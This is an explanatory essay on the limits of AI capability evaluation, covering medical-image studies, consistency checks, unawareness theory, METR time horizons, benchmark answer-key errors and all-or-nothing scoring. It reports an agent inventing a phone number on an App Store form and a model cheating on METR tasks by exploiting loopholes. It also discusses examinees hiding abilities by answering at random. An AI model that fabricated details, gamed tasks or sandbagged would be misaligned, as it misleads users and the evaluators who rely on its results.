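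It is unclear how much of the original result these features explain. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes earlier work that combined known measurements, such as the colour of the retina, the shape of the optic disc and the paths of blood vessels. This gave an AUC of 0.78 in young adults, well below the original 0.97, though the comparison is rough because the populations differ. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* still describes the specific features behind the networks' predictions as elusive.

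The accuracy also varies with the patients. In a 2020 letter on *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues noted that nobody had yet replicated the 0.97. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* then reported 0.93 on UK Biobank images, but the network correctly classified only 78.6% of 252 photographs from a specialist eye hospital. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, got an AUC of 0.80 in a mixed clinical population. These results are well above what the ophthalmologists managed before training, so the evidence for the ability doesn't depend on the original score holding everywhere.

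### Code, proofs, outcomes and contests

Software, like patient records, can provide answers that don't depend on what the evaluator can see. Someone who couldn't write a fast sorting program can run one on a million lists, check that each comes out in order, and time it. A security tester can put a long random string in a protected file and ask a model to retrieve it. If the model returns the string, it got into the file, even if the tester doesn't know how. This is close to the two-ball test, because the tester chose the string and kept it secret, and a lucky guess is practically impossible.

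A formal proof checker, such as Lean, accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules, so it can verify a proof that nobody on the evaluation team could find or follow. People still have to check that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. A manuscript without a formal proof needs expert readers.

An evaluator can sometimes check predictions by waiting for the outcomes, though this is slow when the outcomes are rare. Poplin and colleagues also trained a network to predict which UK Biobank participants would have a major cardiovascular event, such as a heart attack, within five years. Its AUC was 0.70, about the same as the 0.72 of SCORE, a European risk calculator. But only 150 people in the test group had such an event, so the network's AUC is uncertain, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.65 to 0.74.

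Outcomes also cover only what people let the system do. Manheim argues that self-driving cars are already safer than human drivers because they have fewer accidents. But the cars must obey the speed limit, so nobody knows whether they would still be safer at much higher speeds. Medical treatment is even harder to evaluate, because if doctors reject a recommendation that looks wrong, no outcome will show that it was good.

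Contests avoid this problem because rules decide the winner, as with the chess programs. The Elo rating system turns results into a scale. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected score is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A player rated 400 points higher has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10⁻¹), or about 0.91, which means 91 points from 100 games.

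This makes it possible to rank players far stronger than the best human. Suppose program B is 400 points stronger than the human champion, program A is 400 points stronger than B, and program C is 400 points stronger than A. Against the champion, A's expected score is about 0.99 and C's is about 0.999. The champion would lose almost every game to either A or C and could hardly tell which was stronger, but games between A and C would soon show it.

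The formula assumes that strength can be measured on a single scale. Suppose one program always plays rock, another always plays paper, and a third always plays scissors. After an equal number of games against each other, they all have the same rating, although the result of every game is certain. A rating also measures a player's strength only relative to its opponents, so it doesn't show how close any player is to perfect play.

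### Checking answers against each other

Some answers can't be checked against a recorded answer, by running a program or by holding a contest. In such cases, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, propose looking for answers that can't all be right. For instance, a chess position in which neither side can castle has the same value as its left-right mirror image. An evaluator who can't tell who is winning can still show an engine both versions and compare its assessments.

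They applied this approach to chess, forecasting and legal judgments, and found inconsistencies in all three. A chess engine gave opposing assessments of equivalent boards. GPT-4 forecast that sports records would move back and forth over time, although a world record for the 100 metres can only get faster. A model acting as a judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's record.

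As in the graph protocol, the evaluator makes one input from another, so it knows how the two are related. The graph verifier knows which of two graphs it used, even though it cannot tell them apart. The chess evaluator knows that two different-looking boards should get the same assessment, but not what that assessment should be.

Consistency checks are much better at finding mistakes than abilities. A forecaster who gives every event a 50% chance will always pass a check that the probabilities of an event happening and not happening add up to 100%, and a judge who refuses everyone bail will never favor a defendant for having a longer criminal record. Passing such checks is therefore very weak evidence of ability. A model that fails one has given at least one wrong answer, but it may still be strong overall, since even a chess engine that beats every human can contradict itself.

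The check is also only as reliable as the rule it uses. It is a mathematical fact that mirroring a chessboard leaves the game unchanged, but the rule that an extra felony should never help a defendant is a legal judgement, though few people would dispute it.

### When a record helps

A record can help an evaluator detect an ability it lacks only if the record doesn't depend on the evaluator's own judgement. If ophthalmologists had assigned the sex labels by looking at the retinal photographs, the labels would have been little better than coin tosses, and even a network that could tell men from women perfectly would have scored close to chance.

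The examinee must not have access to the record either, except through the ability under test. A hospital marker in the corner of an X-ray could reveal the answer, which is one reason Gichoya and colleagues blanked out parts of the image. Likewise, a model can't demonstrate forecasting ability on an event it has already read about.

Even a good record can't show that an ability is absent. Gichoya and colleagues discuss an earlier study of 1,296 chest X-rays that reached an AUC of only 0.66 for race, and their preprint mentions a network for knee X-rays that could not identify race at all. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2025) lists one earlier network that reached an AUC of 0.60 for sex with 2,170 training images, and another that reached 0.73 with 3,306. Poplin and colleagues had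 used about 1.8 million training images. Someone who had seen only the smaller studies could easily have concluded that retinal photographs contain little information about sex.

The test also works only if the examinee tries. If the friend in the two-ball test wants to hide that she can see colours, she can toss a coin of her own and answer at random. She would reveal her ability only if she deliberately answered wrong too often, since 20 wrong answers are as unlikely by chance as 20 right ones. This problem did not arise with the medical networks, because the researchers trained them directly on the labels. An evaluator who only questions a finished model has less control over whether its answers reflect its abilities.

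Finally, somebody must have thought of the distinction and recorded it. Gichoya and colleagues left out Hispanic patients because the collections recorded that group in different ways, and Native American patients because there were too few of them, so their networks' accuracy for these groups is unknown. In their preprint, Gichoya and colleagues found little earlier work that had looked for race in medical images, and suggest that this was because radiologists don't routinely see or use that information. In the published study, they recommend that medical image collections include self-reported race where possible, so that researchers can look for more of what they call "human-hidden but model-decipherable information". This would help evaluators test for race, but not for distinctions that no collection records.

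## Capabilities that nobody thought to test

In *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998) distinguish unawareness from ordinary ignorance with the example of a man who hires a builder and agrees where the driveway will go. It doesn't occur to him that city regulations might forbid a driveway there. He doesn't know that the rules forbid it, but it would be absurd to say that he knows he doesn't know. If he had merely been unsure about the rules, he could have phoned the city or added a clause to the contract.

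Evaluators can fail to test an ability because they have never thought of it. They then don't commission a test or admit the gap in their report, as they could if they knew they hadn't tested a model's virology skills, so the report looks complete. Low resolution is easier to fix than this lack of awareness, because evaluators who know which distinction they are missing can look for a sharper instrument, a second observer or a set of records.

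### Why partitions leave no room for unawareness

Economists use partitions like Mahran's to describe what an agent knows. An agent knows a fact if the fact is true of every input in the agent's current cell. The judge in the earlier example reads only final answers. When the judge sees a valid solution ending in 5, the same cell also contains a flawed solution ending in 5, so the judge doesn't know that the reasoning is valid. The judge would be just as ignorant if the solution were the flawed one. This ignorance is therefore true of every input in the cell, so the judge knows about it. The same argument works for any partition and any fact, so an agent in this model always knows what it doesn't know.

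This fits a judge who realises that the rubric ignores the reasoning, but not one who has never considered that the reasoning might be flawed.

Some economists tried to model unawareness without partitions, and Dekel and colleagues illustrate this approach with a Sherlock Holmes story. Watson is in a house with a dog that barks at human intruders and a cat that howls at intruding dogs. There may be a human intruder, a canine intruder or no intruder. If Watson hears a bark or a howl, he knows which kind of intruder it is. If he hears nothing, he should conclude that nobody came, but he doesn't realize what the silence means and still considers all three cases possible.

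On a silent night, Watson doesn't know that there is a human intruder. He also doesn't know that he doesn't know, because he considers it possible that the dog barks and he does know. This looks like unawareness, but the model also implies that Watson is aware of being unaware of a human intruder, which can't be right. He is unaware of a human intruder only on silent nights, so in the model his unawareness is the same event as there being no intruder. He is aware of that event because he never knows that there is no intruder and always knows that he doesn't know it.

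Dekel and colleagues prove that a better example wouldn't help. They make three assumptions about unawareness:

1. If you are unaware of something, you don't know it, and you don't know that you don't know it.
2. You never know that you are unaware of a particular thing, although you may know that there is something you are unaware of.
3. If you are unaware of something, you are also unaware of being unaware of it.

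If an agent is unaware of E, then by the third assumption it is also unaware of being unaware of E. By the first assumption, it therefore doesn't know that it doesn't know that it is unaware of E. But by the second assumption, no agent ever knows that it is unaware of E, so the agent fails to know something that is true in every possible state of the world.

Standard models usually assume that agents know whatever is true in every state, which means nobody can be unaware of anything. They also assume that an agent who knows one thing knows everything it implies. Under this second assumption alone, an agent who is unaware of something must know nothing at all, because anything the agent knew would imply the thing it fails to know. Dekel and colleagues then try a much weaker assumption, that anyone who is aware of a statement knows obvious truths about it, such as that it implies itself. Under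 that assumption, an agent who is unaware of one thing is unaware of everything.

Mahran doesn't discuss this theorem. It doesn't invalidate the preprint's proofs, which depend on which inputs an evaluator can tell apart, not on what the evaluator knows about itself. But the theorist draws up the list of inputs, and knows that the twenty solutions differ in their reasoning even if the judge has never thought about reasoning. The formal model shows what an evaluator misses, but not whether the evaluator suspects it. A judge who knows that the rubric is limited has the same partition as one who doesn't, though only the first will ask for a second observer.

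Dekel and colleagues suggest solving this problem by adding states that describe the world as the agent sees it. In these states, a statement the agent has never thought of is neither true nor false. *Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) develops a more general model in which several agents can be unaware of different things. In later versions, each agent's view of the world has its own vocabulary. For example, the judge's vocabulary might cover only right and wrong answers, while the examinee's also covers valid and flawed reasoning.

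Some researchers argue that the standard models can be kept. Fritz and Lederman (2015), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, point out that the theorem needs the three assumptions to hold in every state, including states that exist in the model only to describe what an agent considers possible. They construct a standard model with real unawareness by requiring the assumptions only in states that represent actual situations. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, instead revises the rule that agents know whatever is always true. Neither reply works for models that use partitions, because an agent with a partition always knows what it doesn't know, so the first assumption alone rules out unawareness.

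Fritz and Lederman also distinguish among the meanings of "unaware", two of which matter for evaluators. In the original Holmes story, Inspector Gregory knows what it means for a dog to do nothing, but he doesn't pay attention to it until Holmes mentions it. In an example adapted from Dekel and colleagues, a doctor in the 1940s could not have foreseen AIDS because she had no idea that such a disease was possible. A checklist or a chance remark can correct inattention, but someone has to discover or invent a missing concept.

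### What honest self-reports leave out

Mahran proves that asking an agent what it can't see won't identify the inputs it confuses, even if it answers honestly. A self-report is a reply like any other, so an agent that can't tell two inputs apart gives the same report on both. Suppose someone shows the answer-only judge a valid solution ending in 5, then a flawed one that also ends in 5, and asks each time whether the rubric has missed anything. The judge has to give the same answer both times, so the answer can't reveal that the solutions differ.

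The theorem applies only to inputs shown separately. A page with both solutions side by side is a third input, and the theorem doesn't limit what the judge can notice there. People who can't tell two paint samples apart in different rooms may see the difference when they hold them together. An agent can also learn from someone else that it misses a distinction, as colour-blind people do, and then report this truthfully.

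Mahran distinguishes this problem from the one introspection research usually studies. Even a model that predicts its replies perfectly may not know which inputs it confuses. The preprint cites work in which researchers trained models to predict their own behaviour better than another model could. It also cites work that found no sign of privileged access when models answered questions about their own knowledge of language.

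The corollary covers distinctions an agent lacks. It doesn't cover abilities that a model has but nobody has asked it to use.

### Two abilities found late

In May 2022, researchers at the University of Tokyo and Google reported that adding "Let's think step by step" to questions raised a GPT-3 model's accuracy from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a simpler set. Developers had been using GPT-3 models since 2020.

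Evaluators already had the maths problems and their answers, and they knew that pupils do better when they write out their working. But few had thought of asking a language model to do the same, so its low scores looked like a lack of mathematical ability.

Language models can also sometimes recognise who wrote a text. Eric Drexler, known for his work on nanotechnology, reportedly tried GPT-4's base model, the version before chat training, as a writing assistant. It recognised him from his draft, and when he used it to simulate a conversation about the text, the character kept insisting that Drexler was the author. In another account, a programmer gave a base model two paragraphs of an unpublished blog post. After about two rounds, the model produced a link, with her name in it, to the repository where she kept her drafts.

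These anecdotes don't show how often models can do this, because people are more likely to repeat a striking success than a wrong guess. But the ability is easy to measure once someone thinks of it. Evaluators could collect new texts by known authors, remove the names, and ask the model to choose each author from a list. The correct answers are already recorded, as they were for race and sex in the medical images.

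Ordinary tests were unlikely to reveal this ability. They usually give a chat model a defined task, whereas these cases came from base models freely continuing someone's writing. Developers also train chat models to avoid speculation, so a model that could name the author might decline to guess. Evaluators could miss the ability even when testing for a known danger. For example, they might check whether a model can build a fake website for a phishing attack, but not whether it can find the target's anonymous account by recognising their writing.

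Evaluators tend to expand test suites by making old tests harder. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis et al., 2026) lists five well-known benchmarks that gained successors within two years, including SWE-bench, which tests software repair, and the ARC-AGI puzzles. This approach works well if the next model is a stronger version of the last one, but harder versions of old tests may not reveal a different kind of ability.

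Abilities that seem to appear suddenly often turn out to have grown gradually when researchers score them on a finer scale, so new abilities may be less surprising than they look. Finer scales are useful for this reason, but researchers can only apply them to tasks that somebody has set. Models could have improved steadily at recognising authors over several generations without anyone measuring it.

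### Comparing benchmarks with a model's concepts

One way to look for missing tests is to use the concepts inside a model as a checklist. Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, do this with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature has a short label describing the concept it seems to represent, such as cooking times in recipes. The method has four steps:

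1. Run each benchmark question through the model and record how active each concept is, averaged over the length of the question.
2. Add up each concept's activity across the benchmark and divide it by the average for all concepts. A result of 1 means average coverage, and a result near 0 means that the benchmark barely touches the concept.
3. Average these results across several benchmarks to find concepts that all of them miss.
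4. Ask a language model which of the concepts missing from a particular benchmark ought to be there.

The same measurements can show where a model performs badly. If a concept's activity on question i is sᵢ and the model's score on that question is mᵢ, its score for the concept is

Σ mᵢsᵢ / Σ sᵢ.

Suppose a model gets two questions right and a third wrong, and a concept's activity on the three is 0, 1 and 3. The model's ordinary score is 67%, but its score for the concept is only 25%, because the concept is most active in the question it got wrong. The model may be weak on that concept, or the concept may just appear in hard questions. Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't separate these two explanations.

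In an analysis of ten benchmarks using Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, 314 concepts, about 1% of the total, were missing from all ten. They included explaining why more information is needed and complying with regulations. Nine of the benchmarks each missed at least 30% of the concepts. Much of this is harmless, since a maths test doesn't need to cover football. A separate analysis of SWE-bench, using another small model, was more useful. It found that the benchmark hardly covered compilers or computer security. None of the twelve software projects SWE-bench draws on is a compiler or a security tool.

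The results were fairly stable. The scores changed little when the researchers repeated the main analysis 100 times, leaving out a random fifth of the examples each time. An autoencoder from a different model produced similar themes, though it didn't divide them into the same concepts.

Bohacek and colleagues point out that the method can't find a concept that the model or its autoencoder doesn't represent. It also measures what the questions are about, which may differ from what the model has to do to answer them. A benchmark of questions about poems could activate concepts for writing style and famous poets without including a question about who wrote an unsigned poem. A set of school maths problems would likewise seem to cover arithmetic well, even if nobody had tried asking the model to write out its working. Evaluators could have missed both of the abilities found late even with a map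 that showed no gaps.

### Letting models propose the tests

Language models can also look for untested abilities by inventing tasks. One model proposes a task, the model being tested attempts it, and a judge marks the result. The first model then uses that result to choose the next task. Bohacek and colleagues mention AutoDetect, a 2024 system in which three agents built on language models search for another model's weaknesses. Its success rate was more than 50%, but that figure doesn't measure how many weaknesses the system never looked for.

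Using a model to propose tests works well when evaluators have the relevant concepts but haven't thought to combine them. The model can propose thousands of odd combinations of familiar ideas, and "guess who wrote this" could easily be one of them. The approach works less well when evaluators lack the concept, because the model learned most of its concepts from human writing and has little to build a test from if nobody has described the ability. Having the model being tested write its own tests also brings back the problem with self-reports, since it can't deliberately design a test around a difference it doesn't detect.

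The judge also has to recognise success. If the examinee correctly identifies who wrote an unsigned text but the judge has no record of the author, the answer will look made up. Automatic search therefore works best where a reliable way to check answers already exists, which leaves out many of the abilities people are least likely to have tested.

### Watching models work on long tasks

Kapoor and colleagues recommend "open-world evaluations", in which an AI agent (a model that can use tools and take actions) works on a small number of long, messy tasks, usually in a real setting. People can help the agent with obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested. Evaluators then study the logs of what the agent did instead of relying on a single score.

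In their first test, the agent had to develop a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The researchers were more interested in the bureaucracy of publishing, such as certificates, screenshots, a privacy policy and Apple's forms, than in the programming. They used Claude Opus 4.6 with software called OpenClaw, and gave the agent a virtual computer, an email account and the developer accounts it needed. They also told the agent that it was being evaluated, which matters less in a test of ability than in a test of honesty, since publishing an app requires the same skills either way.

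The agent built a breathing-exercise app and submitted it in about 45 minutes. Apple approved it ten days later. People had to step in five times, four times because of Apple's rules or technical failures and once because the agent couldn't find login details it already had. The whole test cost about $1,000. Only $25 of that was spent on building and submitting the app, and almost all the rest on the agent repeatedly checking whether Apple had replied.

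The logs recorded two behaviours that nobody had designed a test for and that the result alone would not have revealed. When Apple's form required a phone number, the agent made one up, although it had asked for help with the login details. Partway through the wait, it also cut its running cost from $35 an hour to $3, without anyone telling it to save money, by handing the checks to other agents and keeping shorter notes.

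An agent can also pass such a test with flawed work. Apple approved the app even though its sound switch does nothing and its App Store screenshot has formatting errors. The researchers ran the test only once, so it shows that the agent can publish an app but not how often it would succeed.

People still choose the task, and submitting an app wouldn't lead an agent to show that it can recognise an author. They also have to notice what is in the logs, which Kapoor and colleagues warn can run to hundreds of millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) for long tasks. One person reading 250 words a minute would need about two and a half working years to read 100 million tokens, at three-quarters of a word per token. Evaluators therefore need programs to pick out the interesting parts, and those programs may miss behaviour that nobody designed them to find. Publishing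 the logs helps, because outsiders may look for different things. But evaluators can't safely test some dangerous abilities, such as making a pathogen, in the real world.

### Estimating what remains

Evaluators can't name an ability they are unaware of, but they can suspect that such abilities exist, as Dekel and colleagues' second assumption allows. Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate the size of an animal population they can't count directly. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and count the marked ones in a second catch.

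Two teams could search for a model's abilities separately and compare their lists. Suppose one finds 40 abilities, the other finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second team found half of the abilities on the first team's list. If it also found half of all the model's abilities, the total is 60 (40 × 30 / 20). Together the teams have found 50, so about ten abilities remain undiscovered.

The estimate assumes that the first team's discoveries are no easier for the second team to find than any other ability. Two teams with similar training, using similar models to suggest tasks, would probably find the same obvious abilities and overlook the same strange ones, so their lists would overlap heavily and the estimate would be too low. If both teams found the same 40 abilities, the formula would give a total of 40, however many others both had missed.

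## Scales and answer keys that stop separating strong models

A test can cover the right ability and still stop separating strong models as they improve. Manheim points out that AI models now get perfect scores on some of the hardest mathematics and programming tests people take, and so do some people. Those scores don't show who is better or by how much.

Examiners have long had the same trouble with able pupils. Item response theory, the branch of statistics behind many school and psychological tests, gives each examinee an ability θ and each question, or item, a difficulty b. The probability of a correct answer is

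P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

An examinee whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The parameter *a* sets how steeply that chance rises with ability. The curve has the same shape as the Elo formula, with a question in place of the opponent. But unlike a chess program's opponents, which can be replaced with newer, stronger ones, the questions in a fixed test don't get harder.

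### Why easy tests can't rank strong models

Suppose two models with abilities 4 and 5 take two 100-item tests, one easy and one hard, with a = 1 for every item. The table gives their expected scores on each test and how much the gap between their scores typically varies by chance (one standard deviation).

| Difficulty of the items | Ability 4 | Ability 5 | Typical effect of luck on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
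| 0 | 98.2 | 99.3 | 1.6 points |
| 4.5 | 37.8 | 62.2 | 6.9 points |

The weaker model ties or wins about 35% of the time on the easy test, where the gap between the two models is smaller than the noise, but less than once in a thousand attempts on the hard test.

An item's information, a²P(1 − P), measures how much one answer narrows down the examinee's ability. It is greatest when the examinee has a 50% chance of answering correctly, where it equals 0.25 if a = 1. For a model of ability 4.5, an item of difficulty 0 provides about 0.011. All 100 easy items therefore give about as much information as four or five items whose difficulty matches the model's ability.

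The scale starts to flatten well before any model scores 100%. If a developer's models improved in equal steps from ability 0 to ability 5, their scores on the easy test would be about 50, 73, 88, 95, 98 and 99. Someone who plotted only the scores would think progress had almost stopped.

A perfect score on 100 easy items is good evidence that a model's ability is at least 3.5, because a model of that ability gets them all right only about 5% of the time. But it doesn't help to distinguish an ability of 10 from an ability of 50. Hard tests do little to separate weak models. With items of difficulty 4.5, models of ability −1 and 0 would both score about 1 or less, so a test hard enough for the newest models may be useless for comparing them with much older ones.

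### A scale measured in hours

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a scale with no maximum score. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced this scale, the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Task length is the time a human expert needs, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task much faster.

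METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how this works. METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t,

where p is the model's chance of success and t is the human time. The horizon is the value of t at which p is ½, or 2^(α/β). With t in minutes, α = 14 and β = 2 would give 2⁷ = 128 minutes. As Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, point out, this is an application of item response theory. METR's method uses the logarithm of human time as its measure of difficulty.

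METR's scale, measured in hours, has no upper limit, but the 228 tasks in its suite reach only about 30 hours. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR needs both tasks a model can do and tasks it can't to bracket the model's ability. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours.

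In May 2026, METR reported a time horizon of "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview and added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Near the top of the scale, the result depends on a few tasks and how the analyst treats them. METR (2026) reported in March that its results were becoming more sensitive to such choices as models solved more of its task suite. Correcting one modelling mistake had lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% but affected earlier models less.

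METR had a much larger problem in June with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating, meaning breaking a task's rules or exploiting a loophole, than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. R&D World reports the three estimates METR got by scoring those attempts in different ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% horizon |
|---|---|
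| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. If horizons double every four months, as they did on METR's earlier trend, that gap equals about a year and a half of progress. The middle interval extends to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

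METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement. A run in which the model cheats doesn't show whether it could have done the task honestly, so counting the run as a failure may underestimate the model's ability and counting it as a success may overestimate it. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that leaving these runs out discarded data from some of the most informative tasks.

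### Unequal distances along the scale

A scale can also lose resolution in the middle. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 26 models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. A model whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold. Their curves predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than a straight line did on all 12 measures, though most of the improvement was for older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

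Difficulty may not keep rising with task length at the same rate beyond 30 hours. A week-long task may require deeper thought than a day-long one, or it may only require more typing.

Repeating a task adds less information than trying a new one. If every run were independent, METR's simpler model would predict that about 60% of sets of repeated attempts would be all successes or all failures. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% were. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts at the same task mostly confirm which of these groups it belongs to.

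The human times are also uncertain. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid measured time and used an expert's estimate instead. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, added this uncertainty to the calculation, which widened the confidence intervals for the horizons by 14%. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, because successful times alone understate the difficulty of tasks that some experts fail. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that changes every model's horizon by the same factor shifts the trend line without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler couldn't check whether METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people, which might change the slope.

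METR has since extended its tests. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new results in November and warned that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. Some of the new tasks would take people far longer than the old ones, though those times are estimates, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) says in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

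Models did much worse on the work in the update that calls for judgement. METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, similarly found that none of six models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's general index of capabilities, met the standard that the research organisation sets for its employees. Such tests leave plenty of room for models to improve. But a pass/fail mark wouldn't separate those six models either, since they all failed.

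In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that forecasts based on METR's horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. He cites data from inside OpenAI, where the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than those forecasts predicted. His argument is compatible with a ceiling in METR's old suite, which could be both too easy to measure how good the best models are at self-contained programming and too tidy to show how they would do in an ordinary job.

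### When the answer key is wrong

Suppose a test has 100 items, and the reference answers to six of them are wrong. A model that answers every item correctly scores 94. A second model answers 90 correctly, but its ten errors include the six in the answer key, so it scores 96. The second model therefore scores two points higher despite answering ten fewer items correctly.

Such a coincidence is plausible. The person who wrote the key may have believed a common misconception that the model also learned from its training data. Or the test and its answers may have leaked into that data, as Kapoor and colleagues say often happens with prominent benchmarks. In this example, a score above 94 should make evaluators suspicious, but only if they know how many of the key's answers are wrong.

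Errors in the answer key lower a model's score more as the model gets better. If six items have wrong keys, a model that can correctly answer 30% of the items loses about two points on average. A model that can correctly answer every item loses six points, which may be more than the difference between the leading models.

Real benchmarks have had much higher error rates. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. In June 2026, Epoch released a corrected version, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, after finding errors in 42% of all problems. The hardest tier went from 50 problems to 43. Most people can't spot errors in problems that are too hard for them to solve.

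SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix real bugs in open-source software and uses automatic tests to check whether the fixes work. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82, had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. Even if every other problem was sound, that is about 16% of the whole benchmark.

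OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Some tests would reject a repair that differs from the original but is equally good, so a model may score higher by remembering the original than by working out its own.

The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the other 362 problems, because OpenAI chose problems that models had failed to solve. That is a sensible way to find tests that reject good work, but it won't find tests that accept bad work, since models pass those. Kapoor and colleagues mention audits that address this second kind of error by checking whether a project's maintainers would accept the models' repairs.

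Manheim's example of a model that detects cancer before doctors can see it has the same structure. Imagine 1,000 scans, of which 100 show tumours that doctors can see and another 20 show tumours that they can't. If the doctors' labels are the answer key, a model that copies the doctors perfectly scores 100%, while one that detects all 120 tumours scores 98% because the extra 20 are counted as false alarms.

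The hospital could use those patients' later records to correct the key, but a tumour that becomes visible after a year may not have been there at the time of the scan. Still, if 15 of the 20 flagged patients developed a tumour, compared with one in a hundred of the patients the model had cleared, it would be hard to argue that the model had been guessing. The hospital would need to follow up both groups, because checking only the flagged patients could show that the model had been right about them, but not how many tumours both it and the doctors had missed.

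### Scores that count only complete success

Many tests give a mark for a fully correct answer and nothing for anything else, so a wrong answer scores the same as "I don't know". If one model knows 70 answers out of 100 and leaves the rest blank, while another knows 65 and guesses the other 35 from four options each, the second will average about 74 marks and outscore the first despite knowing less. Kapoor and colleagues note that always guessing can raise scores on medical multiple-choice questions while making a model worse at supporting doctors' decisions.

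All-or-nothing marking has a stronger effect on tasks with many steps. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and its mistakes are independent and can't be corrected, it gets all L steps right with probability p^L.

| Chance of getting each step right | Completes 20 steps | Completes 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.2% | under 0.01% |
| 90% | 12.2% | under 0.01% |
| 95% | 35.8% | 0.6% |
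| 99% | 81.8% | 36.6% |
| 99.9% | 98.0% | 90.5% |

The score on the 100-step task would barely change as successive models improved from 80% to 95% accuracy per step. It would then rise sharply, although the errors had been falling all along.

Long tasks can also separate models that look alike on short ones. A model that gets 99% of single steps right seems almost identical to one that gets 99.9% right, but the first has an even chance of completing about 69 steps in a row and the second about 693. A steady fall in the error rate can therefore produce exponential growth in the length of task that a model can complete. Real agents can notice and repair mistakes, which complicates this calculation. METR's repeated runs also suggest that models tend to fail repeatedly on particular tasks instead of failing at random.

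These calculations became important in a debate about "emergent abilities", a term researchers adopted in 2022 for abilities that small language models seemed to lack and larger ones suddenly had. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) examined whether the jumps came from the scoring. They gave GPT-3 models of different sizes problems such as multiplying two two-digit numbers. The share of fully correct answers rose suddenly with model size, but the number of symbols that needed changing in each answer fell smoothly.

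"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" found that more than 92% of the reported emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under just two scoring rules. One gave credit only for an exact match, and the other only when the model rated the correct option highest. With more test questions, smaller models did better than chance at arithmetic even under exact-match scoring, so their earlier scores of zero were partly due to having too few questions. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts will almost always score zero on a test of 100 questions.

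Du, Zeng, Dong and Tang (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, later compared models by their training loss, a measure of how badly they predict text. On some tests, models performed no better than chance until their loss fell below a certain level, even when scored on a continuous scale. So the choice of metric explains many sudden jumps in performance, but probably not all.

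The consequences can be all-or-nothing even when the score is gradual, since a program that is 90% of the way to breaking into a computer hasn't broken in. Evaluators need the strict score to know what a model can do today and the finer score for warning of what the next model might do.

### What it takes to restore the differences

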